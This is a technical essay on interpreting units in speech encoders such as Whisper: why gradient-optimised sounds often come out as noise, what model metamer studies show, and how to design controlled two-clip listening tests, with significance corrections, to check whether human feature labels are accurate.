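The following example is an illustration, not a reported experiment, and its numbers are starting values that may need changing. The target is neuron 0 in the third encoder block of Whisper tiny. The clips that activate this neuron most strongly contain an "m".

1. Freeze the model, and read the neuron's value before GELU at frame 50, one second into the sound.
2. Draw 16,001 random complex coefficients, one for every half hertz from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Set the first to zero and divide the others by their frequency. Treat frequencies below 80 Hz as 80, or rumble will drown everything else. An inverse Fourier transform gives two seconds of waveform.
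3. Scale the waveform to a fixed level, so that the climb cannot succeed by turning up the volume.
4. Shift it by a random amount of up to 80 samples either way, a quarter of a frame, and add Gaussian noise at a hundredth of its level.
5. Pad it to 30 seconds, compute the mel spectrogram with differentiable operations, and run the encoder.
6. Use Adam to change the coefficients so as to raise

$$J = z_{0,50} - \lambda\,\frac{E_{\text{outside}}}{E_{\text{total}}}$$

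where the fraction is the share of the waveform's energy that falls outside the window from 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. Begin with $\lambda=1$.

7. Every 25 steps, measure the neuron on the waveform without the shift and noise. Stop when it matches the neuron's peak on the best real clip, or after 500 steps.
8. Save the result as an ordinary audio file, load it again, and repeat the measurement. A large drop means that the file does not contain what excited the neuron.
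9. Repeat from ten random starts, and keep each starting noise to play before its result.

For neuron 1, which responds to "sh", "ch" and "j", it makes sense to divide by the square root of the frequency in step 2. A plain gradient step then moves a component at 4,000 Hz a tenth as much as one at 400 Hz, rather than a hundredth as much. Neuron 0 should be run again with this setting. Otherwise, if one neuron's sound seems duller than the other's, the difference may be due to the scaling.

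## Why do optimised sounds so often come out as noise?

Without a prior, an optimised sound would probably be noise even if the code were correct and the unit responded to an ordinary speech sound. The argument goes like this:

1. Many different inputs give a unit the same high value.
2. Natural sounds are a small part of those inputs.
3. Gradient ascent stops at whichever of them it reaches first.
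4. So unless a prior steers the climb, the result will rarely sound natural.

### How far the premises hold

That many inputs share a value follows from counting. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give the formula for networks that process graphs, but it holds for any smooth function. Suppose the input has $d$ numbers, and small changes to it can move the output in $r$ independent directions. Then there are

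$$d - r$$

independent ways to change the input slightly while leaving the output almost the same. Two seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second have $d = 32{,}000$. For a single unit $r$ is at most 1, which leaves at least 31,999 free directions. Even a whole layer of Whisper leaves at least 16,000, because the encoder receives only the 16,000 numbers of the mel spectrogram. Some of those directions change little except the phase.

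Such inputs can be far apart. For example, if a layer has two units, $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2 + x_3$, the smooth input (1, 2, 1) and the jagged input (−7, 10, −7) both give (3, 3).

The rarity of natural sounds is harder to quantify. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, measured how concentrated a sound's energy is in time and in frequency. A click's energy is concentrated in time but spread across frequencies, a steady tone's is the reverse, and white noise has energy spread across both. Even on these two measures alone, natural speech is confined to a region near the centre, with noise, clicks, tones and beeps at the extremes. But nobody seems to have measured what share of the sounds that excite a given unit are natural.

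Where the climb stops depends on the unit and the optimiser. Suppose a unit adds up the energy between 300 and 3,000 Hz, so its value is $\sum c_f^2$ over the frequency components $c_f$ in that band. The gradient for each component is $2c_f$, so a step size of 0.5 doubles the component at every step. If three components of the starting noise are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, five steps turn them into 9.6, −3.2 and 6.4. They are 32 times larger but in the same proportions. A vowel with the same energy would excite the unit just as much, but the gradient doesn't lead towards one, so the listener hears filtered hiss.

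Real units are more selective than this, but some evidence about them also fits the argument. Soomro and colleagues' direct search over spectrograms reached lower activations than their search through a decoder, and one experimenter got chaotic sounds from whole channels of wav2vec 2.0. The most careful evidence comes from experiments that matched whole layers instead of exciting single units.

### Model metamers

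In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to image and audio networks. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural image or recording. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) added more networks and controls. Josh McDermott, who worked on both papers, explained to MIT News that if two sounds are equivalent to a good model of human speech recognition, they should also be equivalent to a person who hears them.

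In the 2023 experiments, each auditory metamer began with a two-second clip of somebody reading from the *Wall Street Journal*:

1. Run the clip through the network and store the activations $A$ at one stage.
2. Start a new waveform from very quiet white noise.
3. Run it through the same network to get the activations $A'$, and compute the mismatch $\lVert A-A'\rVert / \lVert A\rVert$.
4. Change the waveform slightly to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights alone.
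5. Repeat for 24,000 steps, halving the maximum step size after every 3,000.

If a stage had only two units, with $A = (3, 4)$ and $A' = (3, 3.5)$, the mismatch would be 0.5 / 5, or 10 per cent. The team used no prior, because a prior would make the sounds more natural and hide differences between the network and human hearing. Many of the units use a function that outputs zero for every negative input, so a unit that starts at zero has no gradient. The team therefore set that function's derivative to 1 for every input at the stage they were matching.

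The two auditory networks, CochCNN9 and CochResNet50, were trained to identify the word in the middle of a clip. Each converts the clip into a cochleagram, a spectrogram-like representation computed with fixed filters modelled on the ear, and then passes it through convolutional layers. Feather and colleagues made metamers at every depth, from the cochleagram to the final word classifier.

Each stage of the network receives only the previous stage's output. A waveform that matches the original at one stage therefore also matches it at all later stages, including the final answer, but it can differ at earlier ones. A sound counted as a metamer only if the network gave it the same word label as the original and its activations were close enough to the original's. On three measures of similarity, the two sets of activations had to match more closely than those of any of a million random pairs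 of training clips.

### What listeners heard

Twenty people took the main listening test online. They heard a two-second sound and typed the word at its midpoint, choosing from 793 allowed words, so a random guess would be right about 0.13 per cent of the time. Each of the 400 clips had a different target word, and nobody heard two versions of the same clip, so participants couldn't carry an answer over from an easy version to a hard one. Participants first had to pass a headphone check and a short practice test, and the team excluded anyone who missed more than one of 16 very easy trials.

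| What people heard | Listeners | The network that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | 86 per cent correct in an earlier laboratory test, and similar online | High accuracy |
| Metamers from early stages | Mostly recognisable, and close to the original sound | High accuracy |
| Metamers from late stages | Mostly unrecognisable, and like noise | High accuracy |

The widening gap between listeners and network was statistically significant for both architectures (P < 0.0001). The network's accuracy stayed high because every metamer had to keep its word label. People could not recognise words in sounds that produced almost the same response in the network's late stages as clear speech did.

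Bad optimisation probably doesn't explain the noise, given the checks that each sound had to pass. In the image networks, where the team examined this directly, the remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people recognised. The noise cannot come from a vocoder either, since the optimisation changed the waveform itself.

The starting point of the optimisation is a more serious concern. If it had started from the original clip, the mismatch would have been zero and the "metamer" would have been ordinary speech. The experiments therefore show that a late layer fails to distinguish some noises from speech, but not what proportion of its metamers are noise. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not sample metamers evenly. They are right that this cannot explain the discrepancy, because a single noise that the network confuses with a word is enough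 to establish it.

### From a whole layer to one unit

Matching a whole layer constrains a sound much more than exciting one of its units. Suppose a unit in a late layer of CochResNet50 responds strongly to a recording of "million". A close metamer of that recording gives nearly every unit in the layer, including this one, about the same value as the recording does, and people may still hear only noise. Gradient ascent on that unit alone constrains only its value, so an even larger set of unrecognisable sounds can satisfy it.

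Early metamers are recognisable because the layer as a whole keeps almost everything about the sound. But a sound optimised for a single unit in that layer may still be a hiss or a buzz, because one unit keeps very little.

A layer may still retain the words even if its metamer sounds like noise. *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* (2026) distinguishes optimising an input to match a layer's activations from training a decoder to reconstruct the input from those activations. If a recording and its noisy metamer have exactly the same activations, the decoder produces the same output for both. That output may be clear speech, because the decoder has learned to supply natural detail.

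### Changes to the network that help

The networks' architecture makes them insensitive to some differences that people hear. When a layer keeps only every second value without first removing high frequencies, a fast pattern can become indistinguishable from a slow one, which is called aliasing. For example, at 16,000 samples a second, a 7,000 Hz tone differs from a 1,000 Hz tone, but keeping only every second sample turns both into a 1,000 Hz pattern. When the 2019 experiments reduced aliasing in the auditory networks' pooling layers, people recognised more of the resulting metamers, but those from the deepest layers remained unrecognisable.

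Adversarial training had a larger effect in the 2023 experiments. This method trains a network to give the right output for sounds with small alterations that people hardly notice but that would otherwise change the output. The team tried alterations to the waveform and to the cochleagram, and trained control networks with random alterations of the same size.

People recognised metamers from networks trained on adversarially altered waveforms better than those from the ordinary network in four of five comparisons. The exception was one version of CochResNet50, which showed no detectable benefit. Training on adversarially altered cochleagrams worked better still, improving recognition in every comparison. The difference in training accounted for at least 84 per cent of the relevant variance in listeners' scores in the cochleagram comparisons, and at least 33 per cent in the four successful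 waveform comparisons. These percentages measure how consistent the improvement was across listeners, not how many more words they recognised. Training on random alterations did not bring the same benefit.

Even so, many metamers from the late stages remained unrecognisable. Across 17 auditory networks, those that better resisted adversarial alterations tended to have more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.63), but mainly because adversarially trained networks did better on both measures. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, Feather and colleagues found no obvious relationship.

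Adversarial training seems to remove insensitivity peculiar to one network. The team played each network's metamers to the other networks, which usually failed to recognise the ones that people failed to recognise. Similarly, Soomro and colleagues found that a second classifier rarely recognised words from spectrograms optimised directly for the first. Adversarial training made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise.

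Retraining Whisper could change the neurons being studied, so it is safer to change the optimisation. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images matched to several networks at once can look natural even at late layers, while those matched to a single network stay unrecognisable. A similar test for speech would optimise one waveform until its activations matched those of a recording in both Whisper and HuBERT. If people recognised the result, it would show what the two encoders have in common, but the sound might leave out something that only Whisper responds to.

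A smoothness penalty is simpler than adversarial training. In an ordinary image network, it made metamers easier to recognise, but not by as much as adversarial training did, and it tended to worsen the match. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 images from the first stage passed the checks. Feather and colleagues add that the equivalent penalty for sound isn't obvious.

### Do transformers behave the same way?

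Nobody appears to have published a listening study of metamers from wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or Whisper. The image experiments are the best guide to the likely result. They included two vision transformers and three convolutional networks trained on larger datasets than the earlier ones, and people's recognition of these networks' metamers still fell towards chance at the last stages. Four self-supervised image networks did little better. So neither a transformer architecture nor training without labels seems to solve the problem, at least in vision.

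Whisper might do somewhat better. CochCNN9 and CochResNet50 only had to name one word, so they could discard everything else. Whisper has to transcribe everything a person says, and classifiers can still identify speakers from its last-layer activations. Feather and colleagues suggest that human hearing may represent words and voices along separate directions instead of discarding the voice, and that training on several tasks might encourage networks to do the same. If a layer keeps more information about a sound, there should be fewer ways for its metamers to differ from the original.

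The closest experiment on Whisper matched its text output. *Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces* (2025) optimises a random spectrogram so that Whisper-large-v3 will transcribe it as "A red apple on a wooden table", then uses Griffin-Lim to convert the spectrogram to a waveform. The spectrogram has 128 × 3,000 = 384,000 numbers and the target is only seven words, so the target constrains the sound much less than a layer's activations would. This makes the experiment a weak test of what Whisper's features respond to, because a strange sound could come from the loose constraint or from Griffin-Lim.

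Recognisers share some of people's tolerance for distorted speech. When Adolfi and colleagues reversed short stretches of speech, their convolutional, recurrent and transformer recognisers tolerated the reversal at roughly the same timescales as people, who understand speech perfectly when the stretches last 5 to 50 milliseconds. But this distortion doesn't depend on any network's weights, whereas metamers are derived from them, so a network that performs like people on reversed speech may still classify a particular noise as a word.

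### Three causes of noise and how to check for them

An optimised sound can be noisy because the network is sensitive to patterns that people ignore, because the optimiser has found input values that never occur in recordings, or because the vocoder fails. These causes can occur together, but each needs a different fix. The metamer experiments show that the network's sensitivity alone can produce noise. They used no vocoder, and their target activations came from real speech, so the objective did not reward extreme activations.

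The easiest first check is on the vocoder, and it involves measuring the unit's value again on the finished waveform. If the value drops sharply, the next test is to put the spectrogram of a real clip that excites the unit through the same vocoder. If the value drops here too, the vocoder is inadequate even for ordinary speech. If the value holds, the vocoder probably works, and the optimised spectrogram is one that no waveform could produce. The remedy in that case is to optimise the waveform instead.

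Comparing the optimised input with real recordings can reveal impossible or extreme values. A researcher can record the normal range of every mel band, limit the optimised spectrogram to those ranges, and measure the unit again. This would catch the over-intense spots that Mishra and colleagues got from their worst setting, but it would miss unusual combinations of normal values. Adolfi and colleagues' map can catch some of these by showing whether the energy is more concentrated or more evenly spread than in speech. A sound outside the map's speech region is suspicious but not necessarily meaningless, because both people and recognisers can understand some distorted speech that lies outside it.

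Suppose a neuron reaches 6 on its best real clip and keeps that value when the clip goes through the vocoder. Here are three possible results from optimising a spectrogram:

| Value on the optimised spectrogram | After limiting it to normal ranges | On the waveform made from the limited version | Likely cause of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | A spectrogram that the vocoder cannot turn into matching sound |
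| 30 | 2 | 2 | Values that never occur in recordings |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Sensitivity to a pattern that people ignore |

The last row still needs a direct test, because the sound might contain some unusual combination that neither check detected. If the noise flutters 30 times a second, for example, one can smooth out flutter at that rate in real clips of "m", keeping the smoothing weak enough that people still hear an "m". If the neuron's value then falls from 6 to 2, its response to ordinary speech depends on the flutter. If the value stays at 6, flutter can excite the neuron but isn't necessary for its response to "m". Removing the same amount of flutter at another rate serves as a control, since any filtering might lower the neuron's value.

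### Is the noise a finding about the unit?

The noise is arguably a valid result, because the unit is a function of the input and the noise is an input that gives it a high value. If somebody has labelled the unit "m" from its top clips, the noise shows that other sounds excite it too, which a search through speech recordings might never reveal. A prior would have hidden this by making the result more familiar. Adversarial training also changed how recognisable metamers were when the method of generating them stayed the same, so the noise must come at least partly from the network. Encoders also receive noise in practice. Aparin and colleagues had to suppress Whisper's false detections of speech in recordings that contained none, and a label based only on clear speech would do little to explain those errors.

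The argument on the other side is that training determines what a network does with recordings like those in its training data, but leaves its behaviour elsewhere largely to chance. Suppose the training data contain only the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and the right output is the same number each time. Both of these functions are perfect:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x + 10x(1-x)(2-x)$$

At $x = 3$, however, the first gives 3 and the second gives 63. Gradient ascent is likely to move into this region, where the answer depends on chance differences in training. Feather and colleagues make a similar point about networks that perform alike on natural signals but respond differently to others. A second copy of the encoder, trained from another random start, might have a neuron for "m" with the same top clips but a completely different optimal noise. The noise would then reflect the peculiarities of one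 copy rather than the response to "m" that both had learned.

People may have such peculiarities too. There could be noises that one person would hear as a word and everyone else as hiss, but nobody can search for them by running gradient descent on a listener's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such peculiarities are unavoidable in a system that recognises speech, because fairly simple changes to their networks reduced them.

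For choosing a label, the second argument seems stronger. A label such as "m" normally describes how the neuron responds to recordings of speech, so a noise unlike any recording is poor evidence against it. The noise does refute the claim that the neuron responds only to "m". The noise is much more informative if removing the same pattern from real speech lowers the neuron's value, because the pattern then affects how the encoder processes ordinary recordings, even if nobody can hear it there.

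## How can a listener test what they think they hear?

When a sound is unclear, people tend to hear what they have been told to expect. Someone who knows that a hiss came from an "m" neuron may hear an "m" in it, so the label needs a test that could show it is wrong.

### Whistles that turn into a sentence

Sine-wave speech is the best-known demonstration. A program tracks the centre frequencies of roughly the first three formants in a recorded sentence and plays a pure tone that follows each one. In *SWS: An Overview and History*, Rubin (2005) describes making the first example in 1977, when a colleague wanted speech-like sounds that nobody could identify. He hoped at most to hear a beat for each syllable, but he clearly heard "Where were you a year ago?" over the whistles. He already knew the sentence, so he played the tones to his wife over the telephone. She understood them too, but Rubin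 admits that he had biased her into treating them as speech.

Controlled experiments followed. In *Speech perception without traditional speech cues* (1981), listeners identified a sentence from three tones, even though the sound was obviously unnatural. What they heard depended on the instructions. In a 1992 mailing-list post, *Re: Al's Experiment*, Remez recalls that people described the tones as radio interference, bad electronic music, equipment failure or a mistake by the experimenter, but recognised the words when asked to attend to the tones as synthetic speech. *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Speech Perception* reports that 16 young adults correctly identified about 87 per cent of the key words in such sentences after very little training.

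However, the tones do contain the words, so the instructions helped people hear something true. Rubin quotes the hearing researcher Al Bregman, who thought that the sudden switch to hearing speech could come either from properties of the signal or from the experimenter's suggestion. Anyone listening to a feature needs to know which of the two caused what they hear.

Listeners can test what they think they hear by including sounds that have the same texture but no message. *Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation* describes sine-wave sounds that combine the frequencies of one sentence with the loudness of another, which makes them unintelligible. Participants judged whether each of 90 sounds contained speech, heard the clear sentences from which the intelligible sounds were made, and then judged the sounds again. Suppose hearing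 the clear sentences raises "speech" answers from 10 to 85 per cent for the intelligible sounds. A rise from 10 to only 15 per cent for the mixed sounds would mean that people have learned to hear the words, while a rise to 80 per cent would mean that they have mostly become more willing to answer "speech" whether or not they hear words.

Several results on audio features lack a control like this. Soomro and colleagues' raters saw the intended word before judging how clear an optimised sound was, which probably raised the scores. Feather and colleagues' listeners had no hint and had to pick the word from a long list, so their failures to recognise late metamers are easier to trust. Sadov presumably knew Reid's labels when he repeated her search, but he labelled neuron 38 differently, which suggests that he did not simply follow them.

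Experience also changes what people hear. Davis notes in *An Introduction to Sine-Wave Speech* that after a few examples, people may understand new sine-wave sentences better at the first attempt. A researcher who has spent a week with optimised sounds may therefore hear speech in what a newcomer hears as whistles. Rubin adds that once people have heard the tones as speech, they find it hard to hear them as non-speech again, so the same person cannot give a naive opinion after an informed one.

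### What happened when people predicted image units

A better test is to have the listener predict which of two new sounds will activate the feature more. Someone who has understood the feature from examples should be able to do this. The prediction can be checked against the encoder's activations, so nobody has to judge whether a label sounds plausible.

Judy Borowski and colleagues ran this test on an image network in 2021. They showed people either natural images from a dataset that strongly activated a unit or synthetic images optimised to do so, then asked which of two new natural images activated it more. People were right 92 per cent of the time with natural examples and 82 per cent with synthetic ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With only one example image, the figures fell to 73 and 65 per cent.

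In the same year, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues gave people a causal version of the task. They covered a patch of an image in one of two places and asked which version the unit would respond to more. People chose correctly 68 per cent of the time with synthetic examples and 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds, including natural images. Without any examples they were right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because covering the main object in a picture usually matters more than covering the background. The synthetic examples therefore added only about eight percentage points, much less than the 18-point gap between 68 per cent and chance.

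Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that optimised images can mislead. They built circuits that respond differently to natural and synthetic inputs. Optimising an image for a unit in such a circuit produces whatever picture the designer chose, while the unit's behaviour on natural images stays the same. They also found that unmanipulated networks process optimised images quite differently from natural ones.

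The warning from Geirhos and colleagues applies most directly to sound, because it doesn't depend on vision. A speech encoder could process an optimised hiss and a recorded "sh" through largely separate routes, and only a test on recordings would show whether a listener can learn anything from the hiss about how the encoder processes the "sh". The accuracies are harder to transfer because listeners have to compare sounds from memory, so the single-example figures may be a better guide to audio than the higher ones. Real clips would probably beat optimised sounds by at least as much as natural images beat synthetic ones, because unconstrained optimisation of audio often produces noise, but this is an untested guess.

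More recent work on audio has mostly given the prediction task to a machine. In 2026, Koriagin and colleagues had a language model label features of a speech generator from each feature's five strongest activations. The same model then rated, from 0 to 10, how well held-out examples matched each label. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen example of the feature gets a higher rating than an example of some other feature, with ties counted as half, so it is close to the accuracy of a two-clip test. AUROC was 0.921 for features that respond to text, 0.653 for those that respond to audio and 0.558 for those that respond to both.

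The audio labels were therefore only slightly better than chance. The problem may be the labels or the model's ability to recognise sounds. Koriagin and colleagues also warn that using one model for both jobs can inflate the scores, because it may repeat its own mistakes, and say the work needs human evaluation. Human checks of Diwan and colleagues' best-supported labels gave similarly modest results, though the two tasks differ.

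### A two-clip test for one feature

Suppose the target is neuron 1 in the third block of Whisper tiny, which responds to "sh", "ch" and "j". The following design is an illustration, not a published protocol.

1. Divide the recordings into two halves with no speaker in common. Examples come from one half and test clips from the other.
2. Divide the first half into five blocks and take the clip with the highest peak from each. Bykov and colleagues choose natural images by blocks like this, instead of taking the top of the whole ranking. A few extreme clips from one speaker then can't fill the list. Add five clips with low peaks for contrast.
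3. From the other half, make 20 pairs of two-second clips. One clip in each pair should have a clearly higher peak than the other. Match the pair for loudness, length and, where possible, the speaker's gender.
4. Put the clip with the higher peak first in a random half of the pairs. A computer should run the test, so that nobody in the room knows the answers.
5. Tell the listener only that a program responds more to some sounds than to others. Play the ten examples, then the pair, and ask which of the two new clips excites the program more. Allow replays but give no feedback.
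6. Ask for a label at the end, so that the listener doesn't commit to a word and then listen for it.

Ten examples and two test clips take 24 seconds to play, so 20 pairs take eight minutes if the listener hears the examples again with every pair. Fifty features would take one person nearly seven hours. Playing the examples only once would cut the time to under two minutes a feature, but would also test the listener's memory.

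The choice of pairs decides what a good score means:

| Clips in the pair | What the listener needs to have noticed |
|---|---|
| "sh" and silence | The neuron responds to speech, or to any sound at all |
| "sh" and "m" | It prefers a hissing consonant |
| "sh" and "s" | It prefers a lower-pitched hiss |
| "sh" and "ch" | It prefers one of two similar sounds |

If the low-peak clips come at random from the dataset, most pairs will be easy, and a listener could get every pair in the first row right while knowing almost nothing about the neuron. A better test would include some low-peak clips that resemble the high-peak ones, such as an "s" that barely activates the neuron.

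### Counting the answers

Someone who guesses on 20 pairs gets ten right on average. The probability of getting 15 or more right is

$$P(X \ge 15) = \frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 per cent. For 14 or more it is 5.8 per cent, so 15 is the lowest score that passes the usual 5 per cent threshold.

A low score on twenty pairs does not show that a feature is unpredictable, although a high score can confirm that it is easy to predict. A listener whose true accuracy is 75 per cent will reach 15 correct answers only 62 per cent of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 65 per cent, close to the machine's score on the audio features, will do so about 25 per cent of the time.

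Chance may also be the wrong baseline. People without examples did better than chance in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, and a person without examples might do the same here by always choosing the busier or clearer clip. If that strategy alone gets 60 per cent right, the probability of 15 or more correct answers rises from 2 to 13 per cent. A separate group should therefore answer the same pairs without hearing any examples, so that the difference between the groups measures how much listeners learned from the examples.

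Using several listeners helps, but their answers are not independent if they all hear the same pairs. Suppose the clips are badly matched for loudness, and the louder one happens to be the right answer in 15 of 20 pairs. Ten people who always choose the louder clip will each score 15. If we treat their answers as 200 separate trials, the probability of getting at least 150 right by guessing is less than one in a billion, yet all ten people made the same mistake about one set of clips. Giving each person a different random set of pairs and then comparing the ten scores avoids most of this problem.

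Testing many features creates a further problem. If 50 features were all impossible to predict, about one would still pass at 15 by luck, and the chance of at least one pass would be 65 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of features. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the features by probability, compares the first with 5 per cent divided by the number of features, the second with twice that, and so on, and accepts everything down to the last one within its limit. About 5 per cent of the accepted features may then be false on average. Here are the first six of ten features, ranked by score:

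| Correct out of 20 | Probability under guessing | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.00002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 18 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 17 | 0.0013 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 16 | 0.0059 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 15 | 0.0207 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 13 | 0.1316 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Bonferroni accepts three features and Benjamini-Hochberg five. With 50 features, Bonferroni would require 18 correct answers out of 20, which a listener with a true accuracy of 75 per cent reaches only 9 per cent of the time. With 60 pairs per feature, it would require 43 correct answers, which the same listener reaches more than three-quarters of the time. More pairs are therefore worth the extra hours if the aim is to judge individual features. If the aim is only to compare layers or methods, testing more features is a better use of the time.

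### Random directions and borrowed labels

A good score doesn't show that the feature is special, because almost any direction in activation space will have top clips with something in common. Suppose a layer has 768 numbers per frame, and its activations have a variance of 100 along one direction, which tracks loudness, and 0.1 along each of the other 767. A random direction of length 1 picks up, on average, a variance of $100/768 \approx 0.13$ from loudness and $76.7/768 \approx 0.10$ from the other directions combined, so more than half of its variance comes from loudness. Its top clips will be loud, and listeners will predict its activations quite well.

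The listener should test random directions in the same way as the feature, with their own examples and pairs, and without knowing which is which. With 19 random directions, a feature that is no more predictable than they are would rank first only one time in 20. The same 19 can be reused for every feature in the layer, though testing several features again requires a correction for multiple tests. The comparison may still favour sparse autoencoder features, because they are zero at most frames while a random direction almost never is, which can make their high and low clips easier to tell apart. Choosing pairs by rank instead of value reduces but does not remove this difference. Ordinary units from the same layer make a useful second comparison.

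Labels need a control too. One person can write a label after listening to the examples, and a second person who hasn't heard them can use it to choose between the clips. In some runs, the second person should unknowingly receive a different feature's label. If people score 16 with the right label, 11 with the wrong one and 12 with none, the label carries information. If they score 16 in all three cases, the pairs were easy and the label didn't help. This test is stricter than asking whether a label fits a clip, because a vague label such as "a man is speaking" fits many clips in a speech dataset.

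### Features that people can hear but cannot name

People can sort sounds without having names for them. For *Neural Representation of Articulable and Inarticulable Novel Sound Contrasts*, researchers reduced a series of vowels to two gliding tones. Eleven people in a pilot study described these sounds as chirps, bird sounds or robot sounds, and never as speech. After one training session, they sorted the sounds with an average accuracy of 97.7 per cent. A listener might similarly learn to predict a feature that responds to a band of noise at 3 kHz, or to the way one telephone codec distorts speech, without being able to label it. Researchers who relied on a table of labels would count that feature as uninterpretable, but a two-clip test would show that the listener can predict it.

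This is also a reason to run a second version of the test that tells listeners after each practice pair whether they were right. A listener who fails without feedback but succeeds on new pairs after practice can hear the relevant property but had not picked it out. Feedback can also teach listeners shortcuts, so they need the same practice with the random directions.

Naming a feature is especially unreliable when it responds to part of a speech sound. Rubin reports that a single tone from a sine-wave sentence never sounds like speech. People hear a whistle, or a bird call if the tone follows the third formant. If a neuron responds to the second formant of a vowel and a mask isolates only that formant, "whistle" may describe the sound accurately but be a poor label for what the neuron responds to in recordings. The listener should hear the isolated sound first and then the whole word.

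Other features will fail the test for reasons that have little to do with the encoder:

- Pitch. A feature may depend on a difference too small for most people to notice, or on pitch relative to the speaker's average, which a two-second clip does not reveal.
- Timing. A feature for the pause before a word is active during silence, while the listener is probably attending to the words on either side.
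- Loudness. Matching the clips for loudness removes the very property that a loudness feature responds to. Such a feature needs a second set of unmatched pairs.
- Channel noise. Laptop speakers can hide a faint hum or codec artefact that the encoder receives in full.

Results can also depend on who is listening. Rubin notes that non-native English speakers usually do very poorly with sine-wave versions of English sentences, and they might also be worse at predicting a feature for an English vowel. For pitch and timing, it is often easier to measure the property in a few thousand clips and correlate it with the feature than to ask people to listen.

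A listener can score highly without having identified what the neuron responds to. If every "sh" in the dataset comes with microphone hiss, a listener who has noticed only the hiss will still score 20 out of 20. An audio version of Zimmermann and colleagues' task would help. The researcher silences the "sh" in one copy of a clip and an equally loud stretch of hiss in another, then asks the listener which copy excites the neuron more. Running both copies through the encoder gives the answer, much like feeding an isolated sound back to the model. Here too, some people will do better than chance without hearing examples, so the test needs a control group that hears none.

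### The comparison that is missing

No study appears to compare clips, masks, resynthesis and optimised sounds on the same audio features. Each listening test on audio models so far uses only one of these methods, and the tests measure different things, such as how clear a word is or how well a sound matches a class, so a rating out of 100 for a mask cannot be ranked against a rating out of 5 for an edited feature.

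The two-clip test would be a fairly simple way to compare the four methods. Five groups of listeners would judge the same pairs of real recordings. Four groups would first hear examples, with a different method for each group, and the fifth would hear none. Each person should hear examples of a given feature from only one method, because someone who has heard a consonant in the real clips may then hear it in the optimised hiss. The resynthesis examples would have to be pairs of edited and unedited speech, so the encoder must already have a good inverter.

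Clips would have an advantage, since the test pairs are recordings too. Borowski and colleagues' natural images had the same advantage, and it is hard to avoid if the aim is to explain how a feature behaves on recordings. Adding some pairs in which a sound has been cut out or moved would show whether masks or optimised sounds do better when the listener has to separate the sound that activates the feature from the sounds that usually occur with it.
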